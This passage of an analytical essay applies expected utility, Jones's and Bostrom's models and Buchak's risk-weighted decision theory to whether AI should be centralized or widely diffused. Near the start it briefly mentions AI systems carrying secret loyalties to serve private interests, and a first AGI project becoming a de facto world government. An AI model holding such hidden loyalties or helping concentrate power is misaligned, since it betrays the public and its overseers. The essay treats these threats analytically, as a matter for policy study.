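The model assumes that less of one risk means more of the other. It also leaves out the cost of delayed benefits.

Some measures could lower both risks. Hadshar and Davidson think that getting a good version of either a single project or several matters much more than the number of projects. They suggest that a central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models close to the best with private companies that adapt and sell them. If there are several projects, they could need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*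 proposes, among other measures, inspecting AI systems for secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions to serve somebody's private interests. Such inspections would be useful whatever c is.

Diffusion might also fail to prevent tyranny. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that after a large enough intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI systems improving AI), the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government. In that case, several projects could compete until one of them won. A catastrophe could also frighten people into accepting a dictator, so reducing the risk of catastrophe could reduce the risk of tyranny too.

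Centralizing can make accidents more likely. A single project has no outside competitors to notice its mistakes, and if it leads China to race harder, both countries may skimp on safety. Adding 0.02c to the chance of catastrophe models this as an extra 2% risk at full centralization. The best policy then becomes c = 0.9K/(K + T). If the two losses are equal, the best c falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Someone who didn't mind tyranny at all would choose c = 0.9 instead of full centralization. If the extra risk at full centralization were 20%, the best policy would be c = 0, however someone ranked the two disasters.

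### Whether lasting tyranny is better or worse than extinction

People who discuss the worst cases often compare tyranny with human extinction. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe covers both extinction and the "permanent blighting" of the future's potential for value. A permanent tyranny could therefore qualify, but the definition does not rank it against extinction.

The tyranny at issue here is one that AI makes very hard to remove. A ruler with loyal AI systems needs fewer human soldiers and officials, who might otherwise refuse orders. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that power-seeking people in authority might remove the safeguards that others had put in place. Both points weaken the obvious argument that tyranny is less bad than extinction, which is that people can recover from tyranny but not from extinction. Past dictators died or lost power, but that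 is weaker evidence of recovery than it looks. Still, it's hard to be confident that any regime would last for thousands of years.

The loss from a tyranny depends on how long it lasts and how bad life is under it. Suppose humanity could have a million more good years, each worth 1. Extinction would lose all one million units. A tyranny that lasts D years, each worth q, would lose D × (1 − q) if everything goes well after it ends.

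| Length of tyranny | Value of each year (q) | Loss compared with extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 years | 0.4 | 0.06% |
| All million years | 0.4 | 60% |
| All million years | 0 | 100% |
| Half a million years | −0.5 | 75% |
| All million years | −0.5 | 150% |

On this way of counting, a tyranny is worse than extinction only if life under it is worse than no life at all and it lasts long enough. The worked example's value of 40 for tyranny fits the second row if the catastrophe there is extinction. Someone who expects a regime that tortures people on a large scale should use a negative value. At −20, T is 120, and the best c in the two-risk model with squares falls from 0.63 to about 0.45.

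The calculation counts the absence of good future lives as a loss, and many people don't accept that. Someone who counts only people alive today will think extinction is terrible because it kills about eight billion of them, but won't count the tyranny's effects on later generations. Someone else may think it is bad to create miserable lives but not bad to fail to create happy ones. On that view, extinction harms only the people who die, while a cruel regime adds new victims in every generation, so tyranny could easily be worse.

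In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019), the economists Martin and Pindyck model disasters that kill people. They find no consensus on the social value of more or fewer people and say they have nothing new to add on the value of life. They use the value of a statistical life, which measures how much money people give up for a small reduction in their risk of death and is estimated at about 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption. They warn that it doesn't show what anyone would pay to avoid certain death, and that when applied to a whole country it can exceed the country's expected GDP for the next 40 years. The value of a statistical life would therefore be a poor way to set K for the worst disasters.

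A proliferation catastrophe also might not cause extinction. One that killed 15% of humanity would meet Bostrom's threshold and leave nearly seven billion people to rebuild. So someone can consistently believe that extinction is worse than permanent tyranny and that permanent tyranny is worse than the kind of proliferation catastrophe that is likely, in which case they should set T above K.

### Why one danger can't be assessed alone

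Governments usually assess one danger at a time, comparing the benefit of averting it with the cost. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this can give the wrong answer when the dangers are large.

In their simplest example, consumption today is 1, and two catastrophes, A and B, are certain to happen later unless someone averts them. Each would halve future consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. The curvature γ is 2, so the value of consuming C is −1/C, and losses hurt more when people are poorer.

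- If society averts neither, consumption is 1 now and 0.25 later, and welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5.
- If it averts only A, consumption is 0.65 now and 0.325 later, and welfare is about −4.62.
- If it averts both, consumption is about 0.42 in both periods, and welfare is about −4.73.

Society would pay up to 40% of consumption to avert A while B remains a threat, and the same to avert B while A remains a threat. Each project costs only 35%, so each passes the usual cost-benefit test. But society does best by averting just one, because paying for the first project leaves people poorer, and giving up another 35% would then hurt them more than averting the second threat would help.

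Averting the worst catastrophe first and working down the list doesn't always work either. In another of their examples, if society can avert only one of three catastrophes, it should avert the largest. But averting all three is better, and averting only the two smaller ones is better still. They also apply the model to seven real dangers, using estimates they describe as speculative. With γ = 2, society should avert five of them but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With γ = 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The probabilities and costs are the same in both cases, so which dangers to accept depends on a value judgment about curvature.

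In the model, if γ is above 1, a background danger makes it more worthwhile to avert the others, because it leaves people poorer and each remaining loss hurts more. The risk of tyranny can have the opposite effect on the value of preventing extinction. On the scale of the worked example, preventing an otherwise certain extinction is worth 100 if a good future follows, but 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94 if there is a 10% chance that tyranny follows instead. Better protection against tyranny therefore increases the value of preventing extinction.

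Martin and Pindyck also consider a single policy that reduces two dangers, such as nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, but centralizing AI may reduce one danger while increasing another. In the two-risk model with squares and both losses at 100, suppose a government assigns one agency to prevent proliferation and another to prevent tyranny. The first agency will ask for c = 1 and the second for c = 0. Granting either request in full would double the expected loss from 5 to 10.

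## The value of foregone benefits

The two-risk model counts only disasters, so a government loses nothing in it by slowing down medicine or economic growth. In the worked example, the loss from slowing them decides the recommendation, and the size of that loss rests on an invented utility of 97 for restricted benefits. Economists can instead estimate such a number from what people pay to reduce their risk of death. The estimate depends mostly on the curvature of the utility function and on whether the benefits of AI come as extra money or extra years of life.

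### Curvature and bounded utility

With a curvature (γ) of 1, extra consumption loses value slowly enough that every doubling adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The usual formula is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where c is consumption and ū is a constant. If γ is exactly 1, the second term becomes log c. The constant is needed because a comparison between wealth and death requires a value for being alive. If death has a utility of zero, ū has to be large enough to make life worth having.

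When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and approaches zero as consumption grows, so utility can never exceed ū, however rich people become. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses American figures to set ū. A year of life in the United States is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. If c = 1 is the current American average for consumption and γ is 2, the formula becomes u = 7 − 1/c. Utility is then 6 at today's consumption and would be 7 with infinite consumption.

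Suppose someone could have infinite wealth immediately, but with a probability x of dying instead. If infinite wealth has a utility of 7 and their present life has a utility of 6, the gamble is worthwhile when (1 − x) × 7 is more than 6, so x has to be below one in seven, or about 14%. With γ = 3, infinite wealth has a utility of only 6.5, and the limit is about 8%. With γ = 1, any chance of death short of certainty would be acceptable. Curvature limits the risk a benefit can justify because it limits how much better than the present the best outcome can be. It describes how good the outcomes are, so it is separate from risk attitude.

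### Growth against extinction

Jones applies this to a planner who can adopt an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but has a one-time probability δ of killing everyone at once. The planner should adopt it if (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI), which gives the cutoff

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

Here U adds up the utility of everyone alive in each future year, giving less weight to later years. Jones assumes a mortality rate of 1% a year and a discount rate of 1% after allowing for births, so the effective discount rate is 2%.

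With γ = 2, the maximum utility is 7 a year, which is worth 7/0.02 = 350 in total when discounted at 2%. Because growth takes time, people fall short of this total by 25 without AI and by about 8.3 with it, which leaves 325 and 341.7. The cutoff δ* is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. An AI that delivered infinite consumption immediately would remove the shortfall and raise the cutoff to 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. This is half of the one in seven above because ordinary growth would have made people much richer anyway.

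| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The left half of the table shows how much a value judgment can matter. Two planners who agree that the AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone should make opposite choices if one has γ = 1.01 and the other has γ = 2. Jones finds the results for γ at or below 1 unappealing because they justify almost any gamble for infinite wealth. He says a large economic literature concentrates on values above 1.

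A simpler version of Jones's model shows that probabilities matter as well. The planner chooses how long to run an AI that gives 10% growth and carries a fixed risk of extinction for each year of use. If the risk is 1% a year and γ is 1, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the best choice is 4.5 years, for a 57% gain and a 4% chance of extinction. But if the risk is 2% a year, the planner should never turn the AI on, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. A 2% chance of losing something worth six times consumption is an expected loss of 12% of consumption, which is more than the 10% gained from growth. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the model can't show which case is closer to reality.

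### Why longer life changes the answer

In the right half of the table, a successful AI also cuts mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29%.

This is because a person who is already rich gains little from consuming more in a given year, but an additional year of life is worth about as much to her as each year she already has. As Jones puts it, mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". In the calculation above, lower mortality reduces the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the highest possible total from 350 to about 467. Curvature then matters much less, and the cutoffs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are only 2.5 percentage points apart. People who expect AI to extend life may therefore be mistaken to focus their arguments on γ.

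Caring more about the future can push the cutoff in either direction. Jones lowers the discount rate for the case of infinite consumption with γ = 2. If AI doesn't affect mortality, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future generations would live longer too. The second result seems to depend heavily on his welfare function, which adds up utility across everyone who ever lives and so counts a larger population as a benefit. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, and the planner accepts up to a 50% chance of extinction in exchange. Someone who doesn't think more people make the world better would accept a much lower risk.

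The acceptable risk also falls as wealth rises. With γ = 2 and no change in mortality, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 7.1% for a person with average American consumption. The same formula gives 14.3% for someone who consumes half as much and 3.6% for someone who consumes twice as much. *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports Jones's suggestion that poorer countries might therefore tolerate more risk from AI than rich ones. In the article, he also worries that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. Their wealth should make them more cautious in his model, so if they do gamble more readily, the cause must be a lower γ or something the model leaves out, such as profit or fame.

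### What safety is worth

The same method can show how much people should give up to reduce a risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, Jones calculates that spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

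Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly think that democratic governments can't base policy on the argument from future generations, because it would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive now. Standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

These estimates are relevant to centralization because restricting AI is another way to give up income for safety. If a restriction costs less than 5% of GDP a year and removes a 1% risk of death over two decades, it would pass the same rough test, provided it didn't add a risk of tyranny. Jones also connects the risk to diffusion in his July 2025 slides on the paper. One of his two versions of existential risk is bad actors using AI to design a much deadlier virus, and he remarks that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are so rare.

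### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Jones's planner counts future generations, while Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people already alive. His 2019 paper argued for strong control of dangerous technology, but from this narrower perspective he finds that people should accept very large risks to get superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day.

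His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, an average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's mortality at the rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, and 1/0.0007 is about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, the break-even point is

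(1 − x) × 1,400 = 40

x = 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Any risk below the cutoff raises life expectancy. The cutoff depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 expected without it, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Bostrom then adds a discount rate of 3% a year, which treats distant years as less valuable. At that rate, an expected 40 years is worth about 18 present years and an expected 1,400 is worth about 33, so the 97% cutoff falls to about 44%. He also counts a year of life after superintelligence as twice as good as a year now, which raises the cutoff. Few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and Bostrom represents this reluctance with a curvature parameter, γ = 0.26, taken from health economics.

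Bostrom's 0.26 isn't comparable to Jones's 2 or 3, because Bostrom's γ applies to quality-adjusted, discounted years of life, while Jones's applies to consumption within each year. Jones discounts future years but otherwise applies no curvature to them. Bostrom's assumption about the value of a longer life is therefore more cautious, even though his number is smaller. If γ were 2 for years of life, without a constant like the one Jones adds, a life of L years would have a value of −1/L. Immediate death would then be infinitely bad, and no risk of it would be acceptable.

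A government may also be able to wait while safety research lowers the risk. The table gives the best delay in Bostrom's models if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Assumptions | Initial risk of 20% | Initial risk of 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All years count equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good afterwards | No delay | 6.7 years |
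| The same, with γ = 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting and curvature both lengthen the waits here, but no wait in the table is much longer than a decade. In a further model, safety research speeds up once researchers can study a finished system. Bostrom summarizes the resulting policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it widely.

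The delays are short partly because Bostrom simplifies 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. About 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), which is under 0.8% of the world's population, so the 2.5% figure overstates the death rate in the first years of waiting by a factor of about three. In the first row of the table, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. Replacing 2.5% with 0.8% lowers that threshold to about 6% and lengthens the delay from eight months to around 11 years. The best delay is probably somewhat shorter than that, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. The 97% figure isn't affected, because it compares total life expectancies.

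### Who would accept the risk

Even on Bostrom's assumptions, people have different reasons to wait. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. To maximize her life expectancy, a person with 5 years left should accept a risk of up to 1 − 5/25, or 80%. A person with 60 years left should accept only 1 − 60/80, or 25%. The old and the sick also have less time to wait for the risk to fall. People with poor or miserable lives have less to lose, so they too should prefer an earlier launch.

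Bostrom adds that many theories of social welfare give priority to people who are worse off, and that this would usually favour launching sooner. An exception is the view that a person has had a full life by about 70 and gains little from living longer. That would favour the young, who have the most to lose from an early disaster, and reduce the value of very long lives. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

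### Objections to the surgery comparison

Most critics object to counting only people alive today. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, also points out that Bostrom mostly measures people's well-being rather than what they want. Many people want humanity to continue, and would refuse a gamble with everyone's life even if it raised their own life expectancy. Haggstrom thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

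In the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this perspective as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people. A commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about extinction, which seems right.

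Another commenter tested how much this matters by rebuilding the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% initial risk and 10% safety progress a year, the delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. So even a fairly small concern for future generations removes most of the reason to hurry.

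Other objections concern outcomes that the model omits.

- Superintelligence might obey a few powerful people who keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Life extension would then make the tyranny worse by making its victims live longer. Suppose there is a 20% chance of 1,400 years in which each year is half as bad as a present year is good. The acceptable chance of extinction falls from 97% to 67%.
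- The long lives might go only to the rich. If 10% of people lived for 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the cutoff would be 77%. If 1% did, it would be 25%. Bostrom says that some people or countries may benefit more than others, but he leaves most of these questions out of his paper.
- Medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait, and he models a sharp fall in mortality before launch. A commenter complained that he never estimates how likely that is. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow so far, though weaker AI might speed it up.

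One commenter pointed to a footnote where Bostrom says x can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, a 97% chance of extinction is no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. Bostrom replied that the simple model only shows the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected numbers are the same. Both replies are fair, but they also mean that nobody should use the 97% figure to guide policy. Haggstrom fears that policymakers will do so anyway, and Bostrom conceded that a commenter's prediction that people would quote the paper carelessly was plausible.

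### From whether to build AI to who should hold it

Jones and Bostrom both ask whether, or when, to go ahead with AI. A single centralized project could still cure diseases, so centralizing AI doesn't mean giving it up. To apply Jones's and Bostrom's models to the choice between centralized and widely shared AI, one has to estimate how much of the benefit a restriction would remove or delay, and who would lose it.

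Jones's formula can turn the first of these estimates into a utility for the worked example. Suppose wide access gives 10% growth and restricted access gives 6%, so restriction removes half of the extra growth. Or suppose growth is 10% either way but mortality falls to 0.5% with wide access and only to 0.75% with restricted access, so restriction removes half of the medical gain. The entries below are utilities for restricted benefits on a scale where extinction is 0 and wide benefits are 100.

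| Curvature (γ) | Half of the extra growth lost | Half of the medical gain lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 82.8 | 79.8 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 85.5 |
| 3 | 99.6 | 85.6 |

With the example's other numbers unchanged, centralizing is better only when this utility is above about 97.7, and only two entries in the table are that high. If restriction mainly makes people less rich and γ is 2 or more, the government should centralize. If restriction denies people much longer lives, the government should diffuse at every value of γ in the table. Advisers who disagree about centralization may therefore disagree about whether a restricted system could still deliver the medicine, which is a factual question about how the restriction would work.

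Restriction might only delay the cures. At the current death rate, about 310 million people, or nearly 4% of those now alive, would die during a five-year delay. If every survivor gets the same long life, as Bostrom assumes, a restriction that prevents all progress against death for five years would have to lower the chance of extinction by about four percentage points to be worth it for people now alive. Centralizing lowers it by that much in the worked example, but also makes tyranny more likely.

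The length of the delay may depend on who is in charge. Bostrom warns that people might keep postponing a launch. Competition would probably prevent this, so he is more concerned about a single dominant actor or an international body with broad discretion over timing. He also lists a shift towards totalitarianism among the possible side effects of enforcing a pause. On the other hand, a developer with a clear lead can use it to take extra precautions, which closely matched developers have little time for.

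The value of foregone benefits also depends on who loses them. With γ = 2, doubling the consumption of someone at a quarter of the American average adds 2 units of utility, while doubling it for someone at the average adds only 0.5. A restriction that mostly excludes poor countries therefore reduces welfare by more than the lost GDP alone would indicate, while one that excludes only the few users who want the most dangerous capabilities could reduce welfare by close to zero.

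The two-risk model can include foregone benefits as a loss proportional to centralization, bc, where c is again the degree of centralization and b is the loss from full restriction (c = 1). Adding bc to the expected loss from the two disasters moves the best policy from c = K/(K + T) to c = (K − 5b)/(K + T), as long as the result isn't negative. If K and T are both 100 and b is 4, the best policy moves from c = 0.5 to c = 0.4. A person who would lose 10 units from full restriction, perhaps because she has a disease that AI might cure, should prefer c = 0.25. If she would lose 20 units or more, she should prefer complete diffusion, even though she thinks tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad and agrees with everyone else about the probability of each.

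## Risk-weighted expected utility

The advisers so far disagree about probabilities, how bad each disaster would be, and what AI's benefits are worth, but they all combine these inputs by multiplying each utility by its probability. Someone could accept every number in the worked example and still object to the multiplication, because she thinks a decision that might end in mass death should give extra weight to the worse outcomes. Expected utility theory has no separate input for this caution, but many people show it in simple gambles, and some philosophers consider it rational.

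### The Allais paradox

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case in 1953. The table shows it as a lottery with 100 tickets, with payoffs from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People choose between A and B, and then separately between C and D.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
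| C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer A to B, since A pays five times as much and is only one percentage point less likely to pay. Most also prefer D to C, since D makes them millionaires for certain and C has a 1% chance of leaving them with nothing.

No utility function fits both preferences. Let u₀, u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring A to B means that

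0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, so 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁

Preferring D to C means that

u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀, so 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀

The two results contradict each other. More curvature doesn't help, because the argument works for any values of u₀, u₁ and u₅.

The conflict comes from tickets 12–100. A and B pay the same as each other on those tickets, and so do C and D, so the sure-thing principle requires people to ignore them. On the remaining tickets, C is identical to A, and D is identical to B. But the common choices suggest that people do care about tickets 12–100, because those tickets help guarantee a million only in D.

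### Buchak's rule

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) allows the common choices. To evaluate an act:

1. Order its possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Start with the utility of the worst outcome, which the act guarantees as a minimum.
3. For each step up to a better outcome, multiply the gain in utility by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well, and add the result.

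With three outcomes, this gives

REU = u(worst) + r(p of middle or better) × [u(middle) − u(worst)] + r(p of best) × [u(best) − u(middle)]

The function r represents the person's risk attitude. It rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only 25% of its value, so the person is risk-averse. She would take any certain amount above 25 units over a coin flip between 0 and 100. If r(p) = √p, she gives extra weight to better outcomes and is risk-seeking.

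Suppose someone has r(p) = p² and values $0 at 0, $1 million at 1 and $5 million at 2. For her, A is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 and B is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, so she prefers A. D is worth 1, while C is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901, so she prefers D. With this r, she makes the common choices whenever $5 million is worth between about 1.2 and 3 times as much to her as $1 million.

The economist John Quiggin had used the same mathematics in 1982 to describe how people behave. Buchak instead offers a rival account of ideal rationality, as Briggs (2015) explains in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book of the same name.

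### How risk attitude differs from curvature

The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but doesn't want to risk having no coffee. Expected utility theory has to represent both with the same curved utility function, although only one of them values a second cup less than the first. Buchak's theory can attribute one person's preference to their taste for coffee, using the utility function, and the other's to their attitude to risk, using r.

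Attributing all caution to the curvature of the utility function also has strange consequences when the stakes grow. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if someone who maximizes expected utility would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. This is because refusing the small gamble at every level of wealth requires her utility function to flatten very quickly. A person who values every dollar equally but has r(0.5) = 0.47 would also refuse the small gamble, but she would risk $1,000 for a gain of $1,128 or more.

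Jones's cutoffs for the acceptable risk of extinction depend on γ but not on r, so someone could agree with him about γ and still want a lower cutoff.

### The worked example with a risk-averse adviser

In the worked example, centralizing gives a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and a 95% chance of restricted benefits. Diffusing gives a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe and a 94% chance of wide benefits. With r(p) = p² and the original utilities:

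Centralizing: 0.99² × 40 + 0.95² × 57 = 90.65

Diffusing: 0.95² × 40 + 0.94² × 60 = 89.12

Diffusing leads by 0.65 under expected utility, but centralizing leads by 1.53 under the risk-averse calculation. The risk-averse calculation roughly doubles the weight on catastrophe for both options, from 5% to 9.75% under diffusion and from 1% to about 2% under centralization. Diffusing loses more because its chance of catastrophe was larger to begin with.

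A much milder risk attitude is enough to change the recommendation. With r(p) = p^k, the two policies are equal when k is about 1.29. A person with that attitude would trade a coin flip between 0 and 100 for a guaranteed 41.

If tyranny and catastrophe swap utilities, so that tyranny is 0 and catastrophe is 40, diffusing wins under both rules.

| Utilities of the disasters | Centralizing, expected utility | Diffusing, expected utility | Centralizing, r(p) = p² | Diffusing, r(p) = p² |
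| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tyranny 40, catastrophe 0 | 93.75 | 94.40 | 90.65 | 89.12 |
| Both 0 | 92.15 | 94.00 | 87.54 | 88.36 |
| Tyranny 0, catastrophe 40 | 92.55 | 96.00 | 88.31 | 92.22 |

In the last row, risk aversion increases diffusion's lead from 3.45 to 3.91. In this example, risk aversion favours the policy that is less likely to cause whichever disaster a person ranks worst. It can therefore be a reason to spread AI widely, if the person fears dictators most, or to restrict it, if they fear engineered plagues most.

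The rule gives extra weight to all the outcomes at the lower end of the ranking, so the second-worst disaster still matters. If catastrophe stays at 0 and tyranny is −20, diffusing leads by 2.45 under expected utility but by only 1.99 with r(p) = p². Its lead shrinks even though it is less likely to end in tyranny, because it is much more likely to end in catastrophe, which is now the second-worst outcome.

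Risk attitude also changes how much the other value judgments matter. With catastrophe at 0, an adviser with r(p) = p² should centralize if the utility of tyranny is above about 14, compared with about 62 for a risk-neutral adviser. The two policies are equal when the utility of restricted benefits is about 95.3, down from about 97.7, so the risk-averse adviser would give up about twice as much of AI's benefits for safety.

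### Measuring utility when people are risk-averse

A utility of 97 for restricted benefits corresponds to accepting a 3% chance of mass death only if the adviser maximizes expected utility. An adviser with r(p) = p² who assigns the same utility would accept only about a 1.5% chance, because 0.985² is about 0.97.

An interviewer who assumed expected utility would therefore record 98.5 for restricted benefits and 63 for tyranny, which the adviser actually values at 40. If he then applied r(p) = p² to these figures, he would count the adviser's caution twice, and centralizing's lead would grow from 1.53 to 4.24.

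A careful interviewer can avoid this by adapting Ramsey's coin tosses. A risk-averse person gives heads a different weight depending on whether it brings the better or the worse result, so the interviewer keeps the weight fixed by offering only gambles in which heads brings the better one. Suppose she is indifferent between "A on heads, D on tails" and "B on heads, C on tails". If she is still indifferent after the interviewer replaces A with A′ and B with B′, the utility gap between A and B equals the gap between A′ and B′. Buchak's representation theorem shows that preferences meeting a condition of this kind, along with others, determine a unique probability function, a unique r, and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit. In principle, then, an observer who sees enough choices can tell the three apart, subject to the problems about state-dependent utility that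 also affect Savage's theory.

### Whether it is rational to give the worse outcomes extra weight

Buchak's argument concerns what counts as choosing good means to one's ends. After settling her utilities and probabilities, a person must still decide how to trade a chance of something better against a chance of something worse. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) summarizes Buchak's answer. Improving an act in one possible outcome, while leaving all others the same, must make it better overall, but the improvement need not count in proportion to its probability. This is why r must always increase, which ensures that an act ranks higher than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of utility and more likely to reach some.

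On Buchak's view, one person may reasonably focus on making the worst result tolerable and another on preserving the chance of the best one, without either being wrong about the facts or about what is valuable. If she is right, two governments could agree on every probability and utility in the example and still rationally choose opposite policies.

Defenders of expected utility have sometimes replied that maximizing it does better in the long run. A casino that takes thousands of bets earns, on average, roughly the expected value of each bet. But a country chooses between centralizing and diffusing AI at most a few times, and a catastrophe could prevent later gains from making up for the loss. Decision theorists now rely less on the long-run argument and more on axioms that they think any rational person should obey.

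One of them is the independence axiom. If you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise to one that gives Y with probability p and Z otherwise. The argument for it is that your choice matters only if the gamble doesn't end in Z, and then it determines whether you get X or Y. You prefer X, so it is hard to see how Z could be a reason to choose the gamble with Y.

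Buchak has to say that Z matters because it affects the gamble as a whole. In the Allais case, an extra 89% chance of a million turns B into a guarantee, and a person may value that guarantee without thinking that any single ticket has become more valuable. Buchak keeps a weaker form of the axiom, which applies when the possible events have the same order from worst to best under each act. Whether one finds the full axiom more convincing than the common Allais choices depends largely on which intuition seems stronger.

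### Choosing in stages

Risk-weighting causes more trouble when people can learn something between decisions. Suppose the worked example also includes a 60% chance that AI turns out to be harmless, in which case the government would drop any restriction at once and people would get wide benefits under either policy. Otherwise, the original table applies.

Someone who maximizes expected utility can ignore the case where AI is harmless, because her choice doesn't affect the outcome there. If AI is dangerous, diffusing it has an expected utility 0.65 higher than centralizing it. Since the probability of danger is 40%, the overall advantage is 0.26. But an adviser with the risk function r(p) = p² gets a different result.

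- If she knows that AI is dangerous, she prefers centralizing, 90.65 to 89.12.
- If she doesn't know yet, she prefers diffusing, 95.57 to 95.50.

This happens because restricted benefits were the best possible result of centralizing but are now one of its worse results. If she centralizes, she has a 40% chance of getting less than wide benefits, and the 3-unit loss from restriction has a weight of 1 − 0.6², or 64%.

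Suppose the adviser can wait a month, without losing anything by the delay, and find out for certain whether AI is dangerous. She knows that if it is, she will want to centralize. Today, the risk-weighted expected utility of waiting is therefore 95.50, and that of publishing the weights immediately is 95.57, so she should publish now to avoid finding out whether AI is dangerous.

She could instead wait and resolve to publish no matter what she learns. That would also be worth 95.57 today, but if the news were bad, she would have to carry out a plan she then thought was wrong. Philosophers have debated for decades whether rational people can stick to such plans or should instead predict their future choices and plan around them.

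*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024) reports that Buchak defends turning down free information in some cases because the information may be misleading. This defense has some merit, because if the adviser learns that AI is dangerous, she will restrict it, and 94% of the time diffusing it would have brought wide benefits. Even so, this seems a poor reason for a government to make an irreversible release a month before it learns whether the release could kill millions. The difference of 0.07 is small, but its direction is a problem for the theory.

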